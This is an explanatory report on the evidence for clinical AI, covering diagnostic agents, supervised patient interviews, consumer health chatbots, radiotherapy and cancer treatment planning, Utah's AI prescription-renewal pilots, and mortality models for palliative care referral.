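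It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from debate between the simulated doctors. Bokov and colleagues point out that these systems usually generate far more text than a model answering once, and that asking one model the same question several times and combining the answers can improve accuracy without any debate. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of computing. A hospital choosing a system should probably give more weight to the underlying model than to the number of doctors it simulates.

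### What the simulation leaves out

The physicians in the 2025 version were 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists. In practice, they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist or discussed them with colleagues. The Science study also compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, not specialist teams. It shows that the system diagnoses rare and difficult diseases better than a general doctor working alone, which would matter most where there is nobody to refer the patient to.

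Every patient in the journal's cases has a disease that someone eventually identified. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives. This is a serious gap because most people who see a primary care doctor with a headache do not have a brain tumour, and a system that excels at finding rare diseases might lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies for many of them. The emergency cases are more ordinary, but they come from records that resemble discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they know much more about what was wrong.

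The simulation also replaces the patient with the gatekeeper, which answers in precise clinical language from a complete file. A real patient may forget a medicine, describe dizziness as weakness or not mention how much they drink. The study counts the price of tests but not the pain, risk or waiting they involve. Since nobody received treatment, it could not measure whether better diagnoses would have improved patients' health.

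Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. Google has already tested AMIE on patients at the same hospital.

### AMIE in a primary care clinic

Brodeur and colleagues ran their study between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice that belongs to the hospital. Many of the researchers worked for Google. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment typed their answers to AMIE's questions up to five days beforehand. AMIE then gave them possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

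The researchers invited adults who were already patients of the practice, spoke English, had a single complaint and could use a laptop or desktop computer. Clinic staff had determined that these patients did not need emergency care. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the period. Of the patients the researchers contacted, 140 agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a conversation with AMIE and 100 finished. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

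A doctor watched every conversation live over a video call on which the patient shared their screen. Seven internal medicine physicians took turns in this role, and none supervised a patient they were due to see at the appointment. They had instructions to interrupt if they saw:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the conversation
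- any potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop.

After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations. Supervisors added something three times, once to ask more about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek urgent help, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, which would be a lot of people if a health system used AMIE for every urgent appointment. The result also comes from patients whom staff had already screened for emergencies.

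The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, in the top three for 73 and first for 55. This is impressive for a system that could not examine anyone or order a test. But the researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later, and in 52 cases no test had confirmed it. The clinicians who made many of these diagnoses had been sent AMIE's list before the appointment. If the list influenced them, some of the agreement is circular. AMIE's accuracy remained high among the 46 patients with a confirmed diagnosis, though somewhat lower than among the rest.

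Doctors also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could read AMIE's transcript, so their opinions were not independent of it, and they also had the advantage of seeing the patient.

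Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits, but for 16 of these they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. For the other 44, they found the material helpful in 75% of visits and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. Some compared AMIE's work to that of a third-year medical student. Patients became more positive about AI after using AMIE. The study had no comparison group of patients who prepared in another way, so it could not show whether AMIE shortened visits, prevented errors or improved anyone's health.

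The study is good evidence that patients will talk to a system like AMIE and that it can collect a useful history. The safety arrangement would be hard to copy because it used a second doctor's time for the entire conversation, and if a clinic has to do that, it would be simpler to have the doctor ask the questions.

### Advice that a physician must approve

Google has tested another design that needs less of a doctor's time. AMIE interviews the patient without giving any diagnosis or advice, then sends its list of diagnoses and a proposed plan to an overseeing physician, who decides what to tell the patient. The physician reviews each case but does not have to be present for the interview. Brodeur and colleagues report that in simulated consultations AMIE gave the overseeing physician better histories, diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors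 did under the same arrangement.

This design prevents patients from acting on bad advice before a doctor has seen it, but it is less effective against a poor interview. A physician can correct a wrong conclusion in the summary but may not learn of a symptom that AMIE never asked about. In the Boston study, reviewers judged AMIE's questions about past illnesses inadequate in two of 98 conversations, about family history in four and about medicines in one. A physician who reads a finished plan may also find it harder to think of alternatives. The supervisors in Boston warned of this risk, and in the trials that Bokov and colleagues review, doctors using AI did not automatically do better than AI alone.

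Physician approval also takes time, so the system needs a separate way to handle emergencies. A patient with crushing chest pain should not have to wait in a queue for a physician to reach their case.

Other services divide the work differently. Doctors rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the French health company Alan, within 15 minutes. This is much cheaper than live supervision, but it might be too slow for a stroke, even if it is probably fast enough for a rash. Hippocratic AI's systems carry out only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and hand patients over to nurses when needed. Babylon Health's older symptom checker worked autonomously, and critics worried about missed diagnoses.

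### AI Consult in Kenya

AI can also check a clinician's work. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, developed AI Consult to do this with a language model from OpenAI. The clinician sees the patient, fills in the electronic record and makes the decisions as usual. At certain points in the visit, the software reviews the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it has found no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician can choose to read, and red marks a possible safety problem that the clinician must look at before going on.

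*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Researchers from OpenAI took part in the study.

These are relative reductions in errors that reviewers could identify from the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When staff followed up with patients, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many felt better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect this way. The study is evidence that AI Consult improves the rated quality of care, but not that it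 improves patients' health.

Unlike a chatbot that clinicians must remember to consult, AI Consult can warn a doctor who is confidently wrong and so has no reason to ask for help. Because these warnings come unasked, the tool's value depends on keeping false alarms low enough that clinicians continue to take the red signals seriously.

### Chatbots without a clinician

Far more people get medical advice from general-purpose chatbots than from any of these supervised systems. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. In the Boston study, 24% of participants had already used a chatbot for their own health. No clinician reads these conversations, and the user decides whether to act on the answer.

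Missed emergencies are the most pressing concern. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had launched for health questions. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's sex and race to obtain 960 responses. In cases that doctors considered emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care 52% of the time. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice became less urgent if the description mentioned that a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

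The 52% figure shows that a chatbot can give accurate information about a disease and still misjudge how soon someone needs help. It does not mean that the chatbot misses half of the emergencies real users describe, because the researchers deliberately chose many difficult cases.

Another problem is that real users have to work out what to tell the chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

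When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they were no better than the control group at choosing where to seek care. Many participants left out important details, and some did not pick the right suggestion when the reply contained several. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

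The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. AMIE's results suggest that a system designed to take a full history can get much more information from real patients. But AMIE's patients had an appointment within days, a doctor watching the chat, and clinic staff who had already ruled out emergencies. Screening still missed two people whose conversations revealed a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that the study was meant to exclude. They had given one reason for the appointment but wanted to discuss another. A public chatbot has to handle such cases without information about who is asking or whether they have a doctor to see afterwards.

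## Treatment planning and prescribing

When AI suggests a diagnosis, a doctor still decides how to treat the patient. Software that plans treatment or renews prescriptions affects patients much more directly, so it matters more who checks its work and when. In radiotherapy, specialists approve every plan before treatment starts. In cancer clinics, language models can propose treatments, which doctors can ignore. Utah has gone furthest towards letting software act alone, with a pilot in which it could eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

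### Radiotherapy

Radiotherapy kills cancer cells with beams of radiation, usually in repeated sessions over days or weeks. Before the first session, staff take a CT scan and outline the tumour and nearby healthy organs on it, slice by slice. For throat cancer, they may have to outline the spinal cord, salivary glands, jaw and many other structures, which can take hours.

Outlining software gives each tiny cube of the scan a probability of belonging to a particular organ, then draws a border around the cubes that score above a threshold. Developers train it on scans that clinicians have outlined. It does well on organs with clear edges, such as the lungs. The treatment target is harder, because it extends beyond the visible tumour. The oncologist adds a margin for cancer cells too sparse to show on the scan, and another for movement and small positioning errors. The first margin depends on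 biopsy results, surgical notes and knowledge of how that cancer spreads, none of which are in the scan.

Another program then works out how to aim the radiation. It divides each beam into thin rays and adds up the dose they deliver to each cube of tissue. The dose to cube *i* is *dᵢ* = Σⱼ *aᵢⱼxⱼ*, where *xⱼ* is the strength of ray *j* and *aᵢⱼ* is the dose it delivers to that cube per unit of strength. The program searches for the strengths that minimise a total penalty, such as Σᵢ *wᵢ*(*dᵢ* − *gᵢ*)², where *gᵢ* is the goal for the cube and the weight *wᵢ* sets how heavily missing that goal is penalised. No solution meets every goal, because the rays have to cross healthy tissue to reach the tumour. Planners traditionally adjust the weights by trial and error. AI planning tools learn from past plans what pattern of dose is achievable for similar anatomy, and set that pattern as the program's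 goal.

The oncologist checks the outlines and approves the plan. A medical physicist checks the dose calculation, often with separate software, and may test a complex plan by delivering it to a block of material fitted with detectors. These checks show whether the machine will deliver the plan correctly, but they often miss a misplaced outline. If the outline leaves out one edge of the tumour, the machine can follow the plan accurately and still undertreat that edge at every session. The oncologist's review of the outlines is therefore the main protection against the most serious AI errors.

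Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS, reviewed AI outlining products in 2023. It found that their outlines were generally similar in quality to manual ones and that most needed only minor edits. Estimates of staff time saved ranged from a few minutes to more than an hour per plan. The institute supported using the products while hospitals collected more evidence, provided that a health professional reviews the outlines.

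How often clinicians edit the outlines is an ambiguous measure of quality, because few edits could mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers are hurrying, and many could reflect personal style. Researchers therefore often use the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. Suppose a tumour fills 100 cubic centimetres and the software outlines 95 of them and nothing else. The score is 190/195, or 0.97 out of 1, even though the missing five cubic centimetres might get too little radiation and the cancer could grow back there. The same omission at the far side of the liver might make no difference. If the software skips a few slices of the spinal cord, the planning program won't include them when it limits the dose to the cord. A better test is to recalculate the dose using the correct outlines and see what the tumour and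 organs would have received.

McIntosh and colleagues tested AI dose planning for prostate cancer at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto and published the results in Nature Medicine in 2021. Oncologists compared an AI plan with a human-made plan for the same patient, without knowing which was which. They judged 89% of the AI plans acceptable and preferred the AI plan in 72% of comparisons. The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 hours to 47.

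The oncologists in Toronto chose the AI plan 83% of the time for past patients, but only 61% of the time when the choice determined a patient's treatment. The share of AI plans they found acceptable fell much less, from 92% to 86%. Tests on old cases may therefore exaggerate how readily doctors will use a system's output. The oncologists had a second plan to compare with the AI's, but a hospital that adopts the software to save time will usually not make a second plan.

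### Treatment advice for cancer

A choice between surgery, radiotherapy and drugs is harder to check than an outline. Hospitals often bring difficult cases to a tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a recommendation. Developers have tried for more than a decade to build software that gives similar advice.

Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, was the best-known early attempt to use AI in treatment planning. It sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Its training relied heavily on hypothetical patients invented by the center's doctors, so it largely reproduced the preferences of specialists at one wealthy hospital. In 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations.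 In one test case, the patient was already bleeding severely, and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

Watson had nevertheless done well in some comparisons with tumour boards. At Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, its advice agreed with the board's in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. The researchers counted a case as agreement if the board's choice was in either of Watson's top two categories. The board also reconsidered the cases where it had first disagreed with Watson, to allow for newer treatments. Both decisions are reasonable, but they made agreement easier to reach than the 93% figure suggests.

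Agreement with a board is a weak measure even under stricter rules, because several treatments may be defensible. Suppose equally good boards would choose treatment A for a patient 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Two such boards would agree only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). An AI system that judged as well as a board would also score 38%, while a program that always named treatment A would score 50%. A simple agreement rate also penalizes proposing the board's second choice as heavily as proposing something dangerous. And if the board never asked what the patient wanted, an AI system can agree with it and still recommend the wrong treatment for that patient.

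Some recent studies score AI answers against checklists instead. In 2025 Ferber and colleagues reported in Nature Cancer on a system that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 tools for analysing scans, interpreting genetic results and searching guidelines. On 20 simulated patients, its answers covered 87% of the points that doctors had listed as necessary, compared with 30% for GPT-4 alone. This shows that the tools helped, but a checklist can still favour the approach its writers had in mind.

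*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score treatment plans that allows for more than one good answer. Twenty senior doctors from 15 Chinese institutions wrote six requirements for each of 40 difficult cases. They classed 139 of the 240 requirements as acceptable outright and 101 as acceptable only under certain conditions. They also recorded fallback options and points on which experts could reasonably disagree. A plan's score, from 0 to 100, reflects how fully it meets the requirements that apply.

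The AI system in the study, MedGPT Clinical Explorer, lists the possible treatments, what doctors must find out before starting each one, and what to do if the findings are unfavourable. In one example, a 68-year-old's lung cancer seemed to have returned after surgery. Radiation might control the tumour, but the patient had scarred lungs and needed oxygen all the time, so it might also cause irreversible lung damage. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, subject to a biopsy, new scans and lung function tests. If the results were unfavourable, it proposed gentler treatment to relieve symptoms, or supportive care alone. A doctor can audit such a plan by checking each condition and what depends on it.

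The researchers asked 250 physicians from 98 institutions to write plans for nine cases each, three without help, three with reference material retrieved from the system's knowledge base, and three with the AI system. Their average scores were 53 without help, 61 with the reference material and 66 with the AI system. More than half of the improvement over unaided work came with the reference material alone.

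Plans the AI system wrote by itself scored 19 points higher than those of physicians using it. The physicians may have left out good suggestions or had sound reasons to reject them. The study can't show which, because it did not record which suggestions they read, accepted or changed. AI judges gave the main scores, and several of the researchers worked for the technology company Medlinker.

The scoring also has weaknesses. When the researchers deleted relevant content from plans, the average score fell by less than one point, and it rose in 15 of 36 comparisons. A plan can also mention everything necessary but connect the parts wrongly, for example by starting a treatment before the test that should decide whether it is safe. Wang and colleagues examined these connections separately by changing the facts of cases. Across 48 altered scenarios, the plans met every requirement in 13, had at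 least one clear gap in 12 and needed a clinician's review in 23. Physicians matched the AI judges' consensus on only about 40% of the individual requirements, so AI judges could not replace physicians in this work.

The study supports using such a system to prepare for a tumour board or to spot omissions in a plan. It does not show that patients would live longer or suffer less. All the cases had been used in developing or evaluating the system, so it might do worse on new ones.

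### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Repeat prescriptions look much simpler, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose. Doctronic, a US company that offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors, proposed that AI could handle them. Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to approve repeat prescriptions, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules if the agency that regulates the profession consents. The contract, signed in October 2025, appears in the office's *Draft Agreement* (2026). The service launched in January 2026.

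A renewal has five steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, and matches the name to the verified identity.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a physician.
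4. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The software either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician.

The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and refer it to a Doctronic physician. In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported that renewals cost $4 each and that patients whose requests the AI did not clear could have a free video visit.

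### From approval of every case to sampling

The agreement set out three phases, each with less human review.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

The most important change in Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah comes at phase two. Physicians still review every renewal, but the patient may already have collected the pills by then, so the system has become autonomous. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says physicians check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires them to review every case.

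The state later made phase two harder to reach. Each group of medications must reach 250 prescriptions and get approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy before it can advance, according to the revised terms in the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Easy allergy renewals therefore can't qualify the system to renew blood thinners.

Even 250 renewals is a small sample for judging safety. If physicians found no serious errors in them, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 per 1,000 renewals, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases.

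### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and considered the remaining 31% too cautious.

For every 1,000 requests, these percentages amount to about 655 renewals that the physician endorsed, 65 renewals that the physician did not immediately accept, 193 appropriate referrals and 87 unnecessary ones. Fierce Healthcare says the number of cases was small, but neither its report nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error around the 91%.

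Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements. In the 9% of recommended renewals that they did not accept, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually considered the extra information unnecessary. Counting approval by either physician raised the agreement rate to 97%.

This higher figure is biased in the AI's favour, because a second opinion on rejected renewals can only raise the approval rate. A fair comparison would also send some approved renewals to a second physician, who might reject a few. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, more usefully reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. As with tumour boards, disagreements among physicians limit what an agreement rate can show.

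The physicians also based their judgements on the information the AI had gathered. As with AMIE's interviews, they could not consider anything the chatbot had failed to ask about, and automation bias may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

Other early evidence was reassuring but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence that the service achieved its main purpose of helping patients take their medicines more reliably.

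### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

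The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and invited the board to review the data. The board is only advisory, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

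The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger. It is less persuasive about the later phases, because phase two removes phase one's safeguard, the approval of every case. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to oppose that step unless there was independent evidence of safety. It argued that agreement rates were not enough and that evaluators should also look for missed problems, wrong approvals and refusals, and worse results for underserved groups.

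The strongest argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals are often not done carefully. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) pointed out that a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also give emergency refills from dispensing records without the prescriber's permission. Patients who cannot get an appointment may run out of medicine. The AI might ask more questions than a busy clinic does.

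The same memo, however, acknowledged that pharmacy records show what a patient was given but not blood pressure, laboratory results or a hospital's decision to stop a drug, and that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. An article in Drug Topics (2026) noted that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's AI cannot.

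The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a video visit. It decided against this because patients without a regular doctor, who might benefit most, could lose access. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of these options and record why any declined. One of its reasons was that the list of about 190 drugs excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list in the signed agreement includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and the memo itself described kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests as useful information that pharmacy records lack.

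The office proposed restoring more human review for some riskier drugs. Patients taking certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, recent procedures and new painkillers before each refill, and any case with a worrying answer would go to a physician. They would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, from Doctronic's list.

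### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic is still in phase one, according to the latest public accounts. Fierce Healthcare reported this about seven months into the pilot and said that the state had begun an independent review of the results. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In its published answers, which also cover pilots announced in October, the state still describes phase two as needing approval. The original term ended in October 2026, and public documents do not make clear whether the state extended it. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

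The required standard can vary greatly between pilots. In a separate pilot, Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and refers patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of its decisions on the first 250 requests, and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall below these thresholds. The comparison is imperfect because Legion covers fewer drugs, but Doctronic's original agreement set no minimum for how often physicians must agree with its AI, although it named this as a benchmark.

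### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots that could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can diagnose acne and issue a first prescription, rather than continuing a treatment that a doctor has already chosen.

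The state has kept the possible harm low by letting Nolla prescribe only creams and gels, and only to adults with milder acne. The software cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, or any other oral medicine. It must also refuse or refer patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

In the first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent physicians must approve each prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. Physicians can review prescriptions after the fact only once the system has reached at least 95% agreement with physicians and has not failed to stop when a safety rule required it. The final stage involves a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. A severe adverse event at any stage would pause autonomous prescribing and restore physician review of every case.

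ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a somewhat different account, in which one physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients and prescriptions for the next 500 are reviewed daily after the fact. It also reports a claim by the company, Nolla, that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Utah now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals before approval and independent auditors examine the decision logs of pilots such as Nolla's.

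## Predicting death to offer palliative care earlier

Some hospitals and cancer clinics use prediction models to estimate which patients will die within the next few months. They aim to prompt doctors to offer palliative care, or to ask patients what matters to them, while there is still time to act on the answer. In trials, these prompts have led to many more conversations and referrals. There is much less evidence that patients are more comfortable as a result, or more often get the care they want.

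### Why palliative care comes late

Patients usually reach a palliative team through another doctor's referral, which often comes in the last days of life. *Predictors of in-hospital death among patients referred to a hospital-based palliative care team* covers 1,142 inpatients whom doctors at one hospital referred between March 2022 and December 2024. Of these, 343 (30%) died during the same stay.

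Doctors tend to overestimate how long patients will live. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that oncologists fail to identify most of the patients who die in the next 6 to 12 months. Death is especially hard to predict in some illnesses. A person with heart failure may go into hospital gravely ill several times and recover, so nobody can tell which episode will be the last.

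Many British doctors use the "surprise question", asking themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died in the coming year. *Recognising dying* (Lester, Tavabie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question's sensitivity ranged from 12% to 96% in different studies. About half of the people it picked out were still alive a year later.

Better forecasts would not remove the other obstacles to earlier palliative care. Doctors worry about taking away a patient's hope. Senior doctors often decide whether someone is dying, although nurses and junior staff spend more time at the bedside. Some oncologists think of palliative care as something for the very end of life. So the programmes researchers have tested usually combine a prediction with some kind of prompt to act on it.

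### From record to conversation

The earlier tools were mostly short checklists. One of them, CARING, used six criteria to find people at risk of dying within a year, according to *Improving palliative care with deep learning*. A prediction model can use far more of the patient's record.

Developers train such a model on past patients' records as they stood on a chosen date, and on whether each patient died in the following six months. They have to remove anything staff added to the records after that date, or the model would learn from information that no doctor had at the time.

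The University of Pennsylvania's health system, known as Penn, built such a model into the weekly routine of its cancer clinics. Its purpose was to prompt serious illness conversations, which are structured talks about a patient's prognosis, goals and wishes. Manz, Parikh and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Every Thursday morning, the model estimates the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week.
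2. The software leaves out everyone with a risk below 10% and lists up to six of the highest-risk patients for each clinician.
3. The clinician gets an email with a link to the list. It also gives the number of serious illness conversations the clinician has held in the past four weeks and compares it with colleagues' numbers.
4. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician gets a text message suggesting a conversation, unless they have ticked a box to decline it or someone has held one in the past two months.
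5. The clinician decides whether to raise the subject and records any conversation on a standard form.

The first two steps use the model, and the others use methods from behavioural economics, such as comparison with colleagues and reminders that arrive unless someone turns them off.

### Choosing a threshold

The threshold determines how many patients staff must see and how many dying patients the system misses. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, 100 of whom will die within six months, and its managers are considering two thresholds.

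| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 80 | 250 |
| Flagged patients who die within six months | 48 | 80 |
| Flagged patients who live longer | 32 | 170 |
| Deaths among unflagged patients | 52 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 32% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 80% |

The hospital's palliative team can see 100 patients. With the high threshold, it can see all 80 flagged patients and keep 20 places for people whom doctors refer in the usual way. But more than half of the dying patients get no flag, so they still depend on a doctor to notice and refer them.

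With the low threshold, the team can see only 100 of the 250 flagged patients. If it sees them in no particular order, it will reach about 32 of those who will die, fewer than the 48 it would reach with the high threshold. If it starts with the highest scores, it will see the same 80 patients as with the high threshold, and then 20 more. Only 32 of the 170 patients between the two thresholds will die, so the extra 20 might include four or five of them. Lowering the threshold therefore helps little when a specialist team has little room for more patients.

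The low threshold makes more sense if someone other than a specialist assesses the patients first. Ward nurses could ask all 250 about pain, breathlessness and worries, and refer the 100 who most need a specialist. Many of the 170 who live longer than six months may need help now, so they would not all be false alarms.

Penn's 10% threshold was low. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed 20,506 patients in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*. Of the 2,261 in the high-risk group, 795 (35%) died by the end of the study. A doctor who took the flag to mean a patient was dying would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time. Only 3.4% of the other patients died, but that group was so large that it accounted for 622 of the 1,417 deaths.

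A threshold that suits one group of patients may not suit another. Ghoshal, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Utility of the Modified Hospitalized‐Patient One‐Year Mortality Risk Score*, found that the score's recommended cut-off did not work for inpatients with advanced cancer, but a higher one did. On a ward where nearly everyone is seriously ill, an ordinary cut-off may flag too many patients to help staff choose among them.

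### Effects on conversations and referrals

The Penn trial began in June 2019 at nine cancer clinics. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic started without the new system and groups of clinics switched to it in random order at four-week intervals. All the clinicians had trained in serious illness conversations, and for about a year they had received weekly emails comparing their numbers with colleagues'. The trial therefore measured what the patient lists, text messages and revised emails added.

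Over 40 weeks, the share of high-risk patients' visits that led to a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Among patients who died, the share with a recorded conversation rose from 19.5% to 31.4%. This is a substantial improvement, but more than two-thirds of the patients who died after the system was introduced still had no recorded conversation.

Conversations also became more common at visits with patients below the threshold, rising from 0.9% to 3.0%. These visits accounted for 752 of the 1,262 conversations held under the new system. Manz, Parikh and colleagues suggest that clinicians had got used to thinking about the risk of death. Another possible reason is that the emails counted conversations with any patient, so clinicians could improve their numbers without using the list. The trial tested all parts of the system together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came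 from the predictions.

Palliative Connect, a pilot on general medical wards, used a model to predict each patient's risk of dying within six months. If the predicted risk was 30% or more, the system triggered a palliative consultation on the second day in hospital unless the ward team declined. *Electronic health record mortality prediction model for targeted palliative care* (2019) compared eight weeks with the system to an earlier eight weeks without it. Consultations rose from 22 among 138 admissions to 85 among 134, and the typical wait for one fell from 2.6 days to 1.2.

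Consultations nearly quadrupled, from 22 to 85. The researchers called this a 74% increase, and others have repeated the figure, but it comes from dividing the 63 extra consultations by the later total instead of the earlier one. A small before-and-after study is weak evidence of what caused the increase, because other things may have changed on the wards between the two periods. Ward teams accepted only 57% of the triggered consultations.

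The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota ran a stronger test in 12 nursing units at two hospitals between August 2019 and November 2020. Its model predicted which patients would need palliative care, rather than which would die, and the system recommended a consultation for those with high scores. *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) reports that patients in the AI group received consultations at a 44% higher rate than patients receiving usual care (95% confidence interval 11% to 92%). The result is less secure because the researchers analysed only 1,717 of the 2,544 patients they randomised.

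Mayo and the software company Bayesian Health have since turned the tool into a product. Pennic (2026), in *Mayo Clinic & Bayesian Health Co-Develop AI-Powered Solution to Expand Palliative Care*, reports the trial's 44% figure as an increase in timely referrals and notes that the trial used an earlier version of the tool.

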